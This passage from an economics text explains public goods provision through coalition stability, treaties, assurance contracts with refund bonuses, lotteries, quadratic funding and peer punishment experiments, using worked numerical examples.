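The three-member scheme is stable, because the outsider would earn less by joining and a member who left would end the scheme. A scheme with all four players is unstable, because any of them could earn 44 by leaving.

More generally, the stable scheme has the smallest number of members for which m × members exceeds 1, so the scheme would stop benefiting the others if any member left. If m stays at 0.4 while the group grows to 100, three members are still enough. They earn 24 tokens each and the outsiders earn 44, whereas everyone would have earned 800 if all 100 had joined. If instead the pot multiplies contributions by 1.6 whatever the group's size, m falls to 0.016 and the stable scheme has 63 members. They earn 20.16 tokens each, barely more than the 20 they started with, so even a very small cost of joining would deter them.

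When players can opt out one after another, the first to do so can leave the others to contribute. McEvoy notes that if a coalition does not need everyone, its members should, in theory, try to be among the first to opt out. In the four-player game, whoever leaves first gets 44, and the other three then have to stay.

### When players value the good differently

The stable scheme in the linear game could contain any three players because all the players were alike. To analyse groups whose members differ, Furusawa and Konishi extend the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. An outcome is in the core if no group of players could do better by making its own arrangement.

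The free-riding-proof core adds the option of leaving to free-ride. The contributors must provide the amount that is best for them jointly and divide the gains so that no member would be better off leaving and enjoying what the remaining members provide, and no subgroup would be better off providing the good by itself. Finally, there must be no other set of contributors that meets these conditions and leaves all its members at least as well off and some better off.

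Suppose four firms value each unit of a public good at 11, 5, 3 and 1, and that providing *a* units costs *a*²/2. A set of contributors then does best by providing as many units as the sum of its members' values. All four together would provide 20 units, for a net gain of 200. But if the first firm left, the others would still provide 9 units, which would be worth 99 to it, so it would need at least 99 to stay. The other firms would likewise need at least 75, 51 and 19. These amounts add up to 244, so a gain of 200 can't give every firm enough to stay.

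The two firms with the highest values can form a stable group. Together they provide 16 units and share a net gain of 128. The first needs at least 60.5, which it could get by providing the good alone, and the second needs at least 55, which it could get by free-riding on the first. Meeting both minimums leaves 12.5 of the gain.

Other groups can also be stable, including some surprising ones.

| Contributors' values | Units provided | Total net gain, outsiders included | Stable? |
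|---|---|---|---|
| 11, 5, 3, 1 | 20 | 200 | No |
| 11, 5, 1 | 17 | 195.5 | Yes |
| 11, 5 | 16 | 192 | Yes |
| 5, 3 | 8 | 128 | Yes |

In the second row, the firm that values the good at 3 stays out while the one that values it at 1 contributes. In the last row, the firm with the most to gain contributes nothing. It receives 88, more than it could get as a member of any stable group, so the other two can't persuade it to join. The largest firm exploits the others here, whereas Olson thought that small members tend to exploit large ones.

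Furusawa and Konishi prove that the free-riding-proof core always contains at least one outcome, though its outcomes are usually inefficient. They also prove that this core matches the outcomes of a two-stage joining game in which players can coordinate on any joint plan that its participants would follow. When they divide an economy's resources among more and more people, the amount of the public good shrinks to zero.

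### Schemes that require everyone to join

The players in the linear game could agree that their scheme will bind only if all four join. A player who refuses then earns 20 instead of 32. Joining is weakly dominant, because a player who joins when someone else refuses loses nothing. Full membership is therefore an equilibrium without fines or payments between players.

The agreement works only if the players stick to it after one of them refuses. The other three would then earn 20 each under the clause, but could earn 24 each by ignoring it and starting their own scheme. If the fourth player expects them to do this, it can expect to earn 44 by refusing, and the clause has no effect.

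Repeated play can make the threat more credible. If the three contribute nothing for one round and the fourth then joins for good, they each lose 4 in that round and gain 8 in every later round, compared with going ahead without the fourth. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. But the three must expect the fourth player to give in, and that player has a reason to hold out if it expects them to give up first.

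Later negotiations don't always undermine participation. *Voluntary participation in a negotiation on providing public goods and renegotiation opportunities* (Hirai and Shinohara, 2024) models members who first produce some of the good and then bargain with outsiders over the final amount. More players join at the start if members will have strong bargaining power later. In some cases everyone joins, and the group produces the efficient amount.

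For example, suppose Ann stays out, and Bea buys only 1.5 units before making Ann a final offer. If the good stays at 1.5 units when Ann refuses, Ann gets 3.81. She would therefore accept an offer to pay 2.4 tokens towards the remaining 3.5 units, which would leave her with 3.82, less than the 4.22 she would have had by joining at the start. Staying out is better for Ann if she has the stronger position in the later talks, because she can then pay little for the extra units. Ellingsen and Paltseva similarly find that a club's membership shrinks as outsiders gain bargaining power over access.

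Hirai and Shinohara think that the participation problem may be less severe than earlier studies suggested, and that voluntary projects to manage international rivers may fit their results.

### Experiments on joining

Experiments can help show whether players go ahead without a holdout. In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (2006), Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl let players in a public goods game set up an institution that penalises members who free-ride. In theory, such institutions can form even if they cover only some of the players, like the three-member scheme above. Players in the experiment often formed institutions, but they were unwilling to set up ones that let others free-ride.

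In the four-player game, a player who behaved like this would give up 4 tokens to stop the outsider from gaining 24. Self-interest can't explain that choice in a single round. But if players expect it of one another, the threat behind an all-must-join clause becomes credible, and full membership is easier to reach than the theory implies.

A similar motive appears in experiments on voluntary contributions in which players first chose whether to take part. Saijo and Yamato report that cooperation emerged through spiteful behaviour, in which players accepted a loss to hurt someone else, in two such studies (Cason, Saijo and Yamato, 2002; Cason, Saijo, Yamato and Yokotani, 2004). Their theory predicts no cooperation, and they leave this discrepancy for future research.

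The example of Ann and Bea suggests how spite could have this effect. If Ann stays out, Bea does best by buying 3 units. If Bea instead bought fewer than about 1.84 units, Ann would end up with less than the 4.22 she could have had by joining. Buying that few would lower Bea's own payoff by about 0.3. But if Ann expects Bea to be that spiteful, Ann does better to join, and Bea avoids the loss.

But willingness to punish outsiders does not guarantee large coalitions. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, found that few players joined when the rules required members to take full account of the benefits to one another. Models of the two-stage game usually assume that members do this, and here their prediction of low participation was correct.

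### Environmental treaties

The two-stage game is also a standard model of international environmental agreements, since no authority can make a country sign. Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each gains 1 from every unit of emissions that any of them cuts, and cutting q units costs a country q²/2. A country acting alone cuts one unit. Treaty members consider the benefit to all members, so each cuts as many units as there are members.

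| Members | Cut by each member | Total cut | Each member's payoff | Each outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

With ten countries, a member of a four-country treaty earns 14, but would earn 15.5 if it left and the other three continued. A member of a three-country treaty gains nothing by leaving, because it earns 11.5 either way. No treaty with more than three members is stable, however many countries there are. In the ten-country case, a three-country treaty raises the total cut from 10 units to 16, while the efficient total is 100.

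Scott Barrett similarly found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty can have many members when cooperation would achieve little more than countries would achieve on their own, but not when the potential gains are large. Wide membership is therefore not good evidence that a treaty has changed much.

Some treaties take effect only if enough countries join, which is a weaker version of an all-must-join clause. Shinohara gives the example of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which could not come into force without Russia's ratification. The European Union negotiated with Russia to secure its participation.

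In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (2016), Marco Battaglini and Bård Harstad found a threat that members would have reason to carry out. Countries in their model also invest in green technology. They have less reason to invest if the treaty will soon expire, because in the next negotiations the others will expect larger cuts from a country that can make them cheaply. A large coalition avoids this problem by signing a long treaty. But if a country stays out, the rest may prefer a short treaty so that they can soon negotiate again and include it. The country that stayed out then loses the benefits of the long treaty.

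The threat depends on the treaty leaving investment unregulated. If members could also agree on how much each must invest, they would no longer need a long treaty to encourage it, and most countries would go back to free-riding.

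## Fundraising rules: refunds, bonuses, lotteries and matching

Most fundraisers cannot compel contributions through taxes or treaties, but they can change the incentive to give. They can refund contributions if the appeal falls short, add a bonus to the refund, enter givers in a lottery, or find a sponsor to match contributions.

### Refundable pledges of any size

In most of the threshold games above, each contribution was a fixed amount. In Bagnoli and Lipman's *Provision of Public Goods* (1989), people can pledge any sum. If the pledges cover the cost, the organiser collects them and builds the project; otherwise everyone gets their money back.

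Suppose a street lamp costs 100 and is worth 60 to each of two neighbours. Any two pledges that add up to exactly 100 are an equilibrium, as long as neither is above 60. If both pledge 50 and one cuts her pledge by 1, she gets her money back but loses a lamp worth 60. In the linear game, by contrast, a player who withholds a token reduces the good only slightly.

It is also an equilibrium for both to pledge nothing, since neither would pay 100 alone. Bagnoli and Lipman rule this out by assuming that nobody makes a dominated pledge, even by mistake. A neighbour never gains by pledging 60 or more, so each knows that the other's pledge will leave more than 40 uncovered. A pledge of 40 or less therefore can't get the lamp built, while a slightly larger one might. Once both pledge more than 40, either can raise their pledge to cover any shortfall and still pledge less than 60 in total, so falling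 short is no longer an equilibrium. Bagnoli and Lipman prove that the same holds for any single project that is worth more to the group than it costs.

The result does not extend directly to several lamps. Suppose each neighbour values a first lamp at 100 and a second at 70, and the lamps cost 100 and 130. Both lamps are worth buying, but to buy both, at least one neighbour must pledge 115 or more. She could cut her pledge by 100 and lose only the second lamp, which is worth 70 to her. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to raise money for one lamp at a time and stop when a round fails, though they need stronger assumptions about how people reason to guarantee an efficient result.

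They also assume that everyone knows the cost and what the lamp is worth to each person. *Threshold uncertainty in the private-information subscription game* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2009) studies refundable pledges when people know only their own values and are unsure of the cost. If every cost up to some high maximum is equally likely, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which each person pledges half the amount by which her own value exceeds the total she expects the others to pledge.

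Suppose two neighbours each value a project at anywhere from 0 to 100, and its cost is anywhere from 0 to 200, with every amount equally likely. They pledge about 17 each on average. The project is worth its cost half of the time, but their pledges cover the cost only 17% of the time. Even with refunds, each neighbour holds back in the hope that the other will pay more.

### Dominant assurance contracts

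Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, adds a payment for people whose pledges fail. An entrepreneur offers everyone the same contract. If enough people accept, each pays a fixed price and the entrepreneur provides the good. If too few accept, the entrepreneur pays a bonus to each person who did.

Suppose ten people each value a good at 15. It costs 100 in total, the price is 12, and the bonus is 2. The table gives one person's earnings when the contract requires all ten people to accept, and when it requires only nine.

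| Others who accept | Ten required: accept | Ten required: refuse | Nine required: accept | Nine required: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 15 |

When all ten must accept, accepting earns 2 or 3 and refusing earns nothing, so accepting is the dominant strategy. Everyone therefore accepts, and the entrepreneur collects 120, spends 100 and pays no bonuses. With a refund alone, even a small cost of signing up would deter someone who expected another person to refuse. The bonus gives her a reason to accept regardless of what she expects others to do.

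An entrepreneur without competitors would raise the price to just under 15 and keep almost the whole gain of 50. Tabarrok expects competition to bring the price down towards 10, each person's share of the cost.

When the contract requires only nine people, accepting is no longer dominant, because anyone who expects the other nine to accept would rather refuse and get the good for free. In the equilibria where nobody randomizes, exactly nine accept, so the group still gets the good. But, as in the threshold games, the members may not be able to agree on who stays out.

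If they can't, in one equilibrium each accepts 82% of the time and the contract succeeds 44% of the time. With a refund but no bonus, each would accept 69% of the time and the contract would succeed only 14% of the time. The bonus still helps, but the entrepreneur pays it often enough to lose about 3 on average. Tabarrok's entrepreneur would therefore require all ten.

### Who bears the risk

If the contract requires everyone to accept, the entrepreneur loses money when even one person refuses. Suppose one of the ten values the good at only 5. That person refuses to pay 12, and the entrepreneur owes the other nine a total of 18. The project fails, although it is worth 140 to the group and costs 100. Setting the requirement at nine would solve the problem only if the entrepreneur knew that exactly one person would refuse.

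Overestimating everyone's value is just as costly. If the good is worth 11 to each person and the price is 12, nine people accept to collect the bonus, and the tenth refuses because accepting would trigger the contract. A comment on *The economics of the asteroid deflection problem* points out that people who don't care about a project may pledge in the hope of a bonus, then feel cheated when the project succeeds and they have to pay. The contract also depends on the entrepreneur paying what she owes. Tabarrok assumes courts can enforce this, as they do with lottery prizes.

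He also considers people who know only their own values. If every value between zero and some maximum is equally likely, and the cost of the good is ignored, the most profitable contract requires about half the group to accept and succeeds about half the time. If values are close together, the entrepreneur can set a price that nearly everyone will accept.

*Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that these contracts raise little money when the organiser can't identify people who value the good highly. Tabarrok wrote that expected profit grows in proportion to the number of people, but the post finds that it grows only with the square root, and his own formula supports this. If values range from 0 to 20, a contract offered to 100 people raises about 40 on average after bonuses, for a good worth about 1,000 to them in total. With 10,000 people, it raises about 400 for a good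 worth about 100,000. People pay only because their acceptance might be decisive, which becomes less likely as the group grows.

If the organiser can exclude people who don't accept the contract, nobody can free-ride. Someone who refuses gets nothing even when the contract succeeds, so everyone who values the good at more than the price should accept, however many acceptances the contract requires.

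### Bonuses in proportion to the pledge

Crowdfunding sites usually let people choose how much to give, so a fixed bonus would reward tiny pledges as much as large ones. Robertas Zubrickas's *The provision point mechanism with refund bonuses* (2014) makes the bonus proportional to the pledge instead.

Suppose the two neighbours who each value the lamp at 60 are offered a 20% bonus on their pledges if the total falls short of 100. Both pledging nothing is no longer an equilibrium, because either could earn a bonus by pledging something. Both have a reason to keep raising their pledges until the total is close to 100. A neighbour who has pledged 49 would then earn a bonus of 9.8 if the appeal failed, but she would gain 10 by adding the last 1 and getting the lamp.

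The bonus also determines how they split the cost. Someone who pledged 55 would gain only 5 from the lamp, and could earn a bonus of almost 11 by pledging slightly less. So neither will pledge more than 50, and in the only equilibrium, both pledge 50. If the lamp were worth 80 to one neighbour and 40 to the other, the same bonus would lead them to pledge 66.7 and 33.3. These are Lindahl prices, and the organiser doesn't need to know anyone's value to reach them.

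The organiser must still choose the right rate. At 20%, the bonuses on pledges of 100 would come to 20, exactly what the neighbours gain from the lamp. A lower rate would leave several ways to split the cost. At a higher rate, at least one neighbour would gain more if the pledges fell just short than if the lamp were built.

### Experiments with refund bonuses

Cason and Zubrickas ran the first laboratory test of refund bonuses in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (2017). People responded to bonuses in the predicted direction but made systematic errors of the kind that quantal response equilibrium describes. In *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses* (2019), Cason and Zubrickas found that bonuses substantially raised the success rate when people could choose among several projects.

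Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, had students at Purdue University play in groups of ten. Each project needed 300 experimental dollars and was worth at least 469 to the group, so every project was worth funding. A project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, who knew only their own value. Students had two minutes to pledge, could pledge as often as they liked, and saw every pledge as it came in. Two projects with different bonus rules were always open at once.

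The organiser's return in the table assumes that carrying out a project really costs 273 or 250, so the organiser keeps the difference if the project succeeds and pays any bonuses if it fails.

| Bonus | Projects funded | Average shortfall of failed projects | Average bonus cost per project | Organiser's return, cost 273 | Organiser's return, cost 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 86 | – | 15.4 | 25.4 |
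| 20% on all pledges | 60.5% | 29 | 21.4 | 3.1 | 17.0 |
| 20% on pledges in the first minute | 67.0% | 50 | 12.8 | 16.4 | 31.8 |

Both bonuses raised the success rate significantly. The difference between them could be due to chance, but the early bonus cost the organiser much less. With a bonus on all pledges, students tended to wait. Of the projects that got close enough for one student to complete, half reached that point only in the last ten seconds, which left little time to settle who would pay. With the early bonus, projects usually reached that point around the halfway mark.

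Projects without a bonus tended to fail by a wide margin. If one of these projects started slowly, students were less likely to give to it later, which fits the conditional cooperation that researchers found in the linear game. On failed projects, 22% of students gave nothing without a bonus, compared with 8% with one.

Cason and colleagues also tried flat bonuses for anyone who pledged at least 30. Contributors funded 63% of projects when the bonus was 6 and 50% when it was 3. Every project was worth funding, so these results don't show how much an organiser would lose by offering bonuses on projects that people don't want.

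That risk may help a promise of bonuses reassure people that a project is good, because an organiser who expects the project to fail has more to lose by making the promise. *Signaling Quality* (Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas, 2025) shows that bonuses can signal quality in this way. Tabarrok argues in Marginal Revolution's *Signaling Quality in Crowdfunding Projects with Refund Bonuses* (2024) that many promising projects fail because potential backers don't trust them, and that crowdfunding has no bank to vet projects for backers.

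The same three researchers have since tested bonuses on the holdout problem, in which a buyer needs several owners to sell but each owner can earn more by refusing while the others agree. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports that by the second half of the sessions, owners offered a bonus made 35% more sales and reached the required number nearly twice as often.

Tabarrok presents refund bonuses as a challenge to Samuelson's view that decentralised pricing cannot provide the right amount of a public good. Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) makes the more limited claim that refund bonuses can produce some types of public good privately. Tabarrok's 1998 paper deals only with getting people to pay for a good whose efficient size is already known, such as a dike that must be six feet high, while Samuelson was also concerned with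 finding out how much of a good people want.

### Lotteries

Many charities sell raffle tickets and use what is left after paying for the prize. In *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries* (2000), John Morgan showed that such a lottery raises more for the public good than asking for donations, even when players care only about their own average earnings.

Suppose the four players from the first section, with 20 tokens each and m at 0.4, can buy lottery tickets for one token each. The winner gets a prize of 20 tokens, and the rest of the money goes into the pot. If sales don't cover the prize, the organiser cancels the lottery and returns the money.

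In equilibrium, each player spends 6.25 tokens on tickets. Another token would add 0.6 to the player's expected winnings and 0.4 to their return from the pot, so the player would just break even. Together, the players spend 25 tokens, which leaves 5 for the pot. Each earns 20.75 on average, compared with 20 when nobody contributes.

A ticket benefits the other players by adding to the pot but harms them by lowering their chances of winning. The harm partly offsets the benefit that a giver would otherwise ignore. For N players and a prize of R, the formula for ticket sales is

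total spent on tickets = R × (1 − 1/N) / (1 − m)

Ticket sales exceed the prize only if m × N is above 1, which is also the condition for the good to be worth funding. If players got nothing from the pot, they would spend only 15 tokens on tickets for a prize of 20.

Larger prizes raise more. With a prize of 64, the players spend all 80 of their tokens on tickets, 16 go into the pot after the prize is paid, and each player earns 22.4 on average. That is still below the 32 they would each earn by contributing everything directly, because most of the money goes to the winner instead of the pot. Morgan proved that a large enough prize can bring provision close to the efficient amount, but players need enough money to buy the tickets.

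Morgan and Martin Sefton tested the theory in *Funding Public Goods with Lotteries* (2000). Lotteries provided more of the good than voluntary contributions did, and larger prizes increased the amount. People also bought more tickets when the good was worth more to them, as the theory predicts.

### Rewards for giving more than average

In 1996, Josef Falkinger proposed a rule that rewards people who give more than the average of everyone else's gifts and penalizes people who give less. Both the reward and the penalty are proportional to the difference, at the same rate. They always add up to zero across the group, so the rule needs no outside money.

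In the four-player game, a rate of 0.7 is enough to make contributing everything dominant, because each token contributed returns 0.4 from the pot and 0.7 from the rule. If three players contribute all their tokens and the fourth contributes none, the fourth earns 44 from the game but pays a penalty of 14. That leaves 30, less than the 32 it would earn by contributing everything.

When each additional unit of the public good is worth less than the last, the outcome is efficient only if the rate is exactly 1 − 1/N. Each giver then stops when another unit is worth 1/N to her. At that point, the N givers together value another unit at 1, which is what it costs.

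The argument works only if everyone gives something. With Ann and Bea, whose payoffs are x + b ln y, the rate would be 0.5. Bea would want 6 units and Ann only 4, so Bea would provide all 6, which is more than the efficient 5. Ann would give nothing, pay a penalty of 3, and be worse off than without the rule.

Falkinger, Ernst Fehr, Simon Gächter and Rudolf Winter-Ebmer tested the rule in *A Simple Mechanism for the Efficient Provision of Public Goods* (2000). Contributions moved towards the efficient amount as soon as they introduced the rule, and stayed close to the equilibrium.

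Outside the laboratory, the rule needs someone who can collect penalties from people who give little, and a charity cannot do that. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, add that the rule requires a full list of the people it covers and works poorly for goods that serve small communities. If a town applied it to a chess club, residents who don't play chess would pay penalties for giving nothing.

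### Quadratic funding

Sponsors often match gifts at a fixed rate. Buterin and colleagues cite New York City, which at the time added six dollars for every dollar of a small gift to a candidate for city office. Fixed matching reduces free-riding, but the right rate depends on how many people benefit. If a sponsor adds one dollar for each dollar given, people give until another dollar of funding is worth 50 cents to them. That is efficient for two identical people, but for 100 identical people the sponsor would need to add 99 dollars to each dollar given.

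Under Buterin and colleagues' rule, now usually called quadratic funding, the match adjusts to the number of givers and the size of their gifts. If person i gives cᵢ, the project receives

funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √c_N)²

One gift of 10 produces funding of 10, because squaring its square root gives 10. Ten gifts of 1 produce 10² = 100, of which the givers supply 10 and a sponsor or the taxpayer supplies the other 90.

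To see why the rule is efficient, let S be the sum of the square roots. When person i gives a little more, funding rises by S / √cᵢ for each extra unit she gives. She stops when this increase is worth exactly what it costs her:

marginal benefit to person i × S / √cᵢ = 1, or marginal benefit to person i = √cᵢ / S

This sums to S / S = 1 over all the givers, so their combined benefit from another unit of funding equals its cost, as Samuelson's condition requires.

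For Ann and Bea, the efficient amount is 5 units. Under quadratic funding, Ann gives 0.8, Bea gives 1.8, and a sponsor adds the remaining 2.4. Under Lindahl prices, Ann had a reason to claim that she didn't want the good, but here she would be worse off giving nothing, because there would be no match without her gift.

### Who pays for the match

The proof assumes that givers ignore where the matching money comes from. That is reasonable if a wealthy sponsor pays, but if taxpayers do, each gift also raises the giver's taxes. Buterin and colleagues find that in a large society where everyone takes this into account, giving may stop when another dollar of funding would still bring the public about two dollars of benefit. The problem is small for projects that benefit only a few people, as long as everyone else cannot give negative amounts to cut a project's funding.

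No sponsor can promise an unlimited match, so Buterin and colleagues suggest that the sponsor pay only a fraction of the match to stay within its budget. If the fraction is 10%, the sponsor would add 9 to ten gifts of 1, instead of 90, for a total of 19. People then give less than the efficient amount, but each gift still adds more to the total than it would without the match.

### Collusion and fake identities

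Quadratic funding pays a project more for many small gifts than for one large gift of the same total, so a donor can increase the match by posing as many people. If she splits a gift of 10 equally among ten accounts, the project receives 100, and with 100 accounts it would receive 1,000. If the project is her own, she keeps the match. Buterin and colleagues assume that the organiser can verify donors' identities.

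*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates how much an attacker could gain from fake accounts in organisations whose members vote with blockchain tokens. Some of these organisations have considered counting the square root of each member's tokens to limit the power of large holders. Using past votes at five organisations, the paper calculates that under square-root counting, an attacker who split tokens among many accounts could match the honest vote with between 1/1,172 and 1/4,039 of the money needed under ordinary token voting. The figures cover only voting, but quadratic funding has the same weakness because it also takes the square root of each person's contribution.

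Real people can gain in a similar way by working together, and checking identities does not prevent this. Suppose two people each run a project and have 1 to give. Each project receives 1 if each person funds only their own, but (2 × √0.5)² = 2 if each person gives half to each project. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) describes the same trade in square-root voting, where it multiplies each person's voting power by √2.

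A group that decides on its gifts together will also ask for too much funding. If ten people split every gift equally, each unit they give produces ten units of funding. They gain by giving more until another unit of funding is worth only 0.1 to the whole group, and the sponsor pays the other 0.9 of its cost.

### Funding rounds at Gitcoin

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods, has used quadratic funding since soon after the method was invented. Foundations and companies supply a matching pool for each round, usually between $50,000 and $200,000. The platform calculates each project's match with the formula, then scales the matches to fit the pool. Projects compete because a larger match for one leaves less for the others.

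For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had managed rounds. Six complained that the formula favoured the most popular projects, and several called it a "popularity contest". Donors had little time to compare projects, so they often gave to those they already knew, and a project could gain more by advertising than by improving its work.

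Miller and colleagues prove that quadratic funding provides too much of a good when givers care about one another. Suppose ten people benefit from a project, and each values a benefit to any of the others a tenth as much as the same benefit to herself. They give as if the project were worth 1.9 times as much as it is. With a payoff like Ann's and Bea's, they would end up with 1.9 times the efficient amount. Altruism helps when people pay for a good themselves, but here the match already corrects for free-riding. If the matching pool is fixed, the extra money comes from other projects.

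The alternative pays a larger match when supporters come from different groups. Gitcoin has little information about its donors, so it treats everyone who gave to the same project as a group. Two donors to a project add little to each other's match if they support all the same projects, and more if their other projects differ. This also makes it harder to profit from fake accounts that all give to one project.

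Between late 2023 and the time of the study, Gitcoin hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million. Organisers chose the new formula, or a mixture of it and the original, in 32 of them. All eight interviewees thought the new formula distributed money better, and in simulations with 25 people it produced at least as much total benefit as the original.

The new formula also has drawbacks. One interviewee pointed out that it penalises donors who independently reach the same conclusion about which projects are good. Four worried that it would reduce participation, because a gift no longer always increased a project's match and advertising became less effective. Miller and colleagues designed the formula themselves, and their evidence comes from organisers' choices and opinions, not from measuring what the funded projects achieved.

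## Punishment, reward and enforcing institutions

Most fundraisers can only make giving more attractive, but a group that can fine its members can also make free-riding less profitable. Someone has to impose the fine, though, and this usually takes money or effort that a self-interested member would rather leave others to spend.

### How large a penalty must be

In the four-player game from the first section, each player has 20 tokens and m is 0.4. A player earns 12 more tokens by keeping all 20 than by contributing them, whatever the others do. If a free-rider is certain to lose more than 12 tokens afterwards, contributing everything becomes the better choice.

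The penalty must also apply to players who contribute only some of their tokens, because otherwise a player could avoid it by contributing one token. A penalty that grows with the shortfall prevents this, as long as it takes more than 1 − m, or 0.6, for each token withheld.

When free-riders are not always caught, deterrence depends on the expected penalty. An authority that catches half of them must take more than 24 tokens from each one it catches. Large fines cannot make up for very poor detection, because a lone free-rider has only 44 tokens to lose. If the authority can take no more than that, it must catch at least 27% of free-riders.

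Mistakes raise the necessary fine further. A player who may have to pay even after contributing has less to gain by contributing, so the condition becomes

(chance of a fine for free-riding − chance of a fine after contributing) × fine > 12

If free riders are fined 80% of the time and contributors are wrongly fined 10% of the time, the fine must be more than about 17 tokens. With a fine of 18, everyone contributes and earns 30.2 on average, compared with 32 if no one were wrongly fined. The grim trigger strategy did far worse under similar errors, because a single false report ended cooperation permanently.

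### Why punishment is also a public good

Many groups have no authority to impose fines, but their members can punish one another. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) used the same four-player game but let players see what everyone contributed and then buy "punishment points", each of which takes away 10% of another player's earnings for that round. A lone free-rider who has earned 44 loses 4.4 per point, so three points leave 30.8, less than the 32 the player would have earned by contributing. If the three contributors buy one point each, each pays one token.

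Players can punish only after contributions have been made, so in a single round a self-interested player gains nothing by spending a token on punishment and never does so. Other self-interested players can foresee this, so the threat doesn't affect them and nobody contributes. This is the second-order free-rider problem, in which everyone benefits when someone punishes free-riders but would rather someone else did it.

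Punishing can be profitable if the players will meet again and the free-rider responds by contributing. Suppose three punishment points are enough to make the free-rider contribute in the next round, which raises each of the others' earnings from 24 to 32 tokens. One player could buy all three points for 4 tokens, since the price per point rises with the number bought, and would gain 4 tokens overall. But the other two would each gain 8 without buying any points, so the three contributors face a volunteer's dilemma. If they can't agree on who should punish, each does so 29% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, and 35% of the time nobody does.

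In a large group, even a sole punisher may gain nothing. If 100 players contribute to a pot that multiplies contributions by 1.6, a free-rider who starts contributing 20 tokens brings each of the others only 0.32 tokens per round. The free-rider gains 19.7 tokens by holding back, compared with 12 in the four-player game. The fine must therefore be nearly two-thirds larger, though each of the others has less reason to pay for it.

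### Making punishment worthwhile by repeating the game

Players can solve the second-order problem if their future cooperation depends on who punishes as well as who contributes. Suppose the four players contribute everything in each round. If one contributes less, each of the others buys one punishment point, and then all go back to contributing everything. If anyone fails to punish, everybody stops contributing permanently.

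A player who refuses to punish saves one token but loses 12 in every later round. With a probability δ of another round each time, punishing is in that player's interest if

1 ≤ 12 × δ / (1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/13, about 0.08

Under the grim trigger, δ had to be at least 0.5, because the loss of future cooperation had to outweigh the 12 tokens gained by free-riding. Here the fine removes that gain immediately, so future payoffs only have to outweigh the one token it costs to punish. A defection also does much less damage, because cooperation resumes in the next round.

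The players must be able to see who punished, and the game must not have a known last round. Otherwise cooperation would unravel from the end, just as it does without punishment. Fehr and Gächter cite a model by Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) in which self-interested players who can expel defectors cooperate until the round before the last.

A threat of this kind can enforce other rules just as well. For example, players could sustain a rule that each gives exactly five tokens and anyone who gives more loses money. Boyd and Richerson made this point in the title of their 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

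### Paying for enforcement in advance

A group can also hire an enforcer before anyone contributes, so that fines no longer depend on whether players want to punish afterwards. But the group has to pay the enforcer, and players who don't pay still benefit. Toshio Yamagishi named this problem in the title of a 1986 paper, *The Provision of a Sanctioning System as a Public Good*.

Paying for an enforcer may still be easier than paying for the original good. Suppose the enforcer costs 24 tokens, paid from the players' savings, and takes 13 from anyone who withholds their contribution. Each player would earn 12 more with the enforcer, so none of them would pay 24 alone. If all four pledge 6, each gains 6 overall, and anyone who withdraws loses that gain because the enforcer is no longer funded. Since the enforcer must be funded in full or not at all, this is another threshold game, and it is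 also an equilibrium for nobody to pledge.

Once the enforcer is in place, it can fine people who don't help pay for it, as states do with taxes. But the group must pay the enforcer even when everyone obeys, whereas the threat of punishment by other players costs nothing until someone free-rides. In this example, an enforcer who costs more than 48 tokens per round would leave the group worse off than no cooperation would. Players might not need an enforcer if they promise in advance to pay one another for contributing and something makes those promises enforceable.

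### People who punish at their own expense

Fehr and Gächter designed their experiment so that self-interest could not explain any punishment. They had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in either order. Some stayed in the same group, and others joined a new group each round. Everyone knew when the game would end. The screen listed the other players in a random order each round, so nobody could build a reputation. The table gives average contributions out of 20 tokens.

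| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the students in fixed groups contributed everything, whereas 53% of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions jumped as soon as punishment became possible, before anyone had used it, which suggests that the students expected others to punish free-riders.

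Free-riders were right to expect punishment. In fixed groups, students who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, more than twice as many as it takes to deter a lone free-rider. Students who were punished after contributing less than all their tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time in fixed groups and 78% of the time in changing ones.

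Experiments suggest that people don't punish only because they hope, even mistakenly, to benefit later. In an earlier working paper with the same title, Fehr and Gächter (1999) describe a further treatment in which no two students ever met twice. Contributions and punishment were not significantly different from those in the groups that changed at random. *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation* reports an experiment in which players didn't learn about punishment during the game. If people punished only to influence later play, they should have punished less, but they punished slightly more. Fehr and Gächter attribute the willingness to punish mainly to anger at free-riders.

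A few people angry enough to punish free-riders can make contributing the best choice for players who would never punish anyone themselves. Suppose a self-interested player in the four-player game thinks that each of the other three, independently, has the same chance of being a punisher who would buy three points against a free-rider. Contributing then earns the player more than free-riding if that chance is above about 30%.

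### Choosing a group with sanctions

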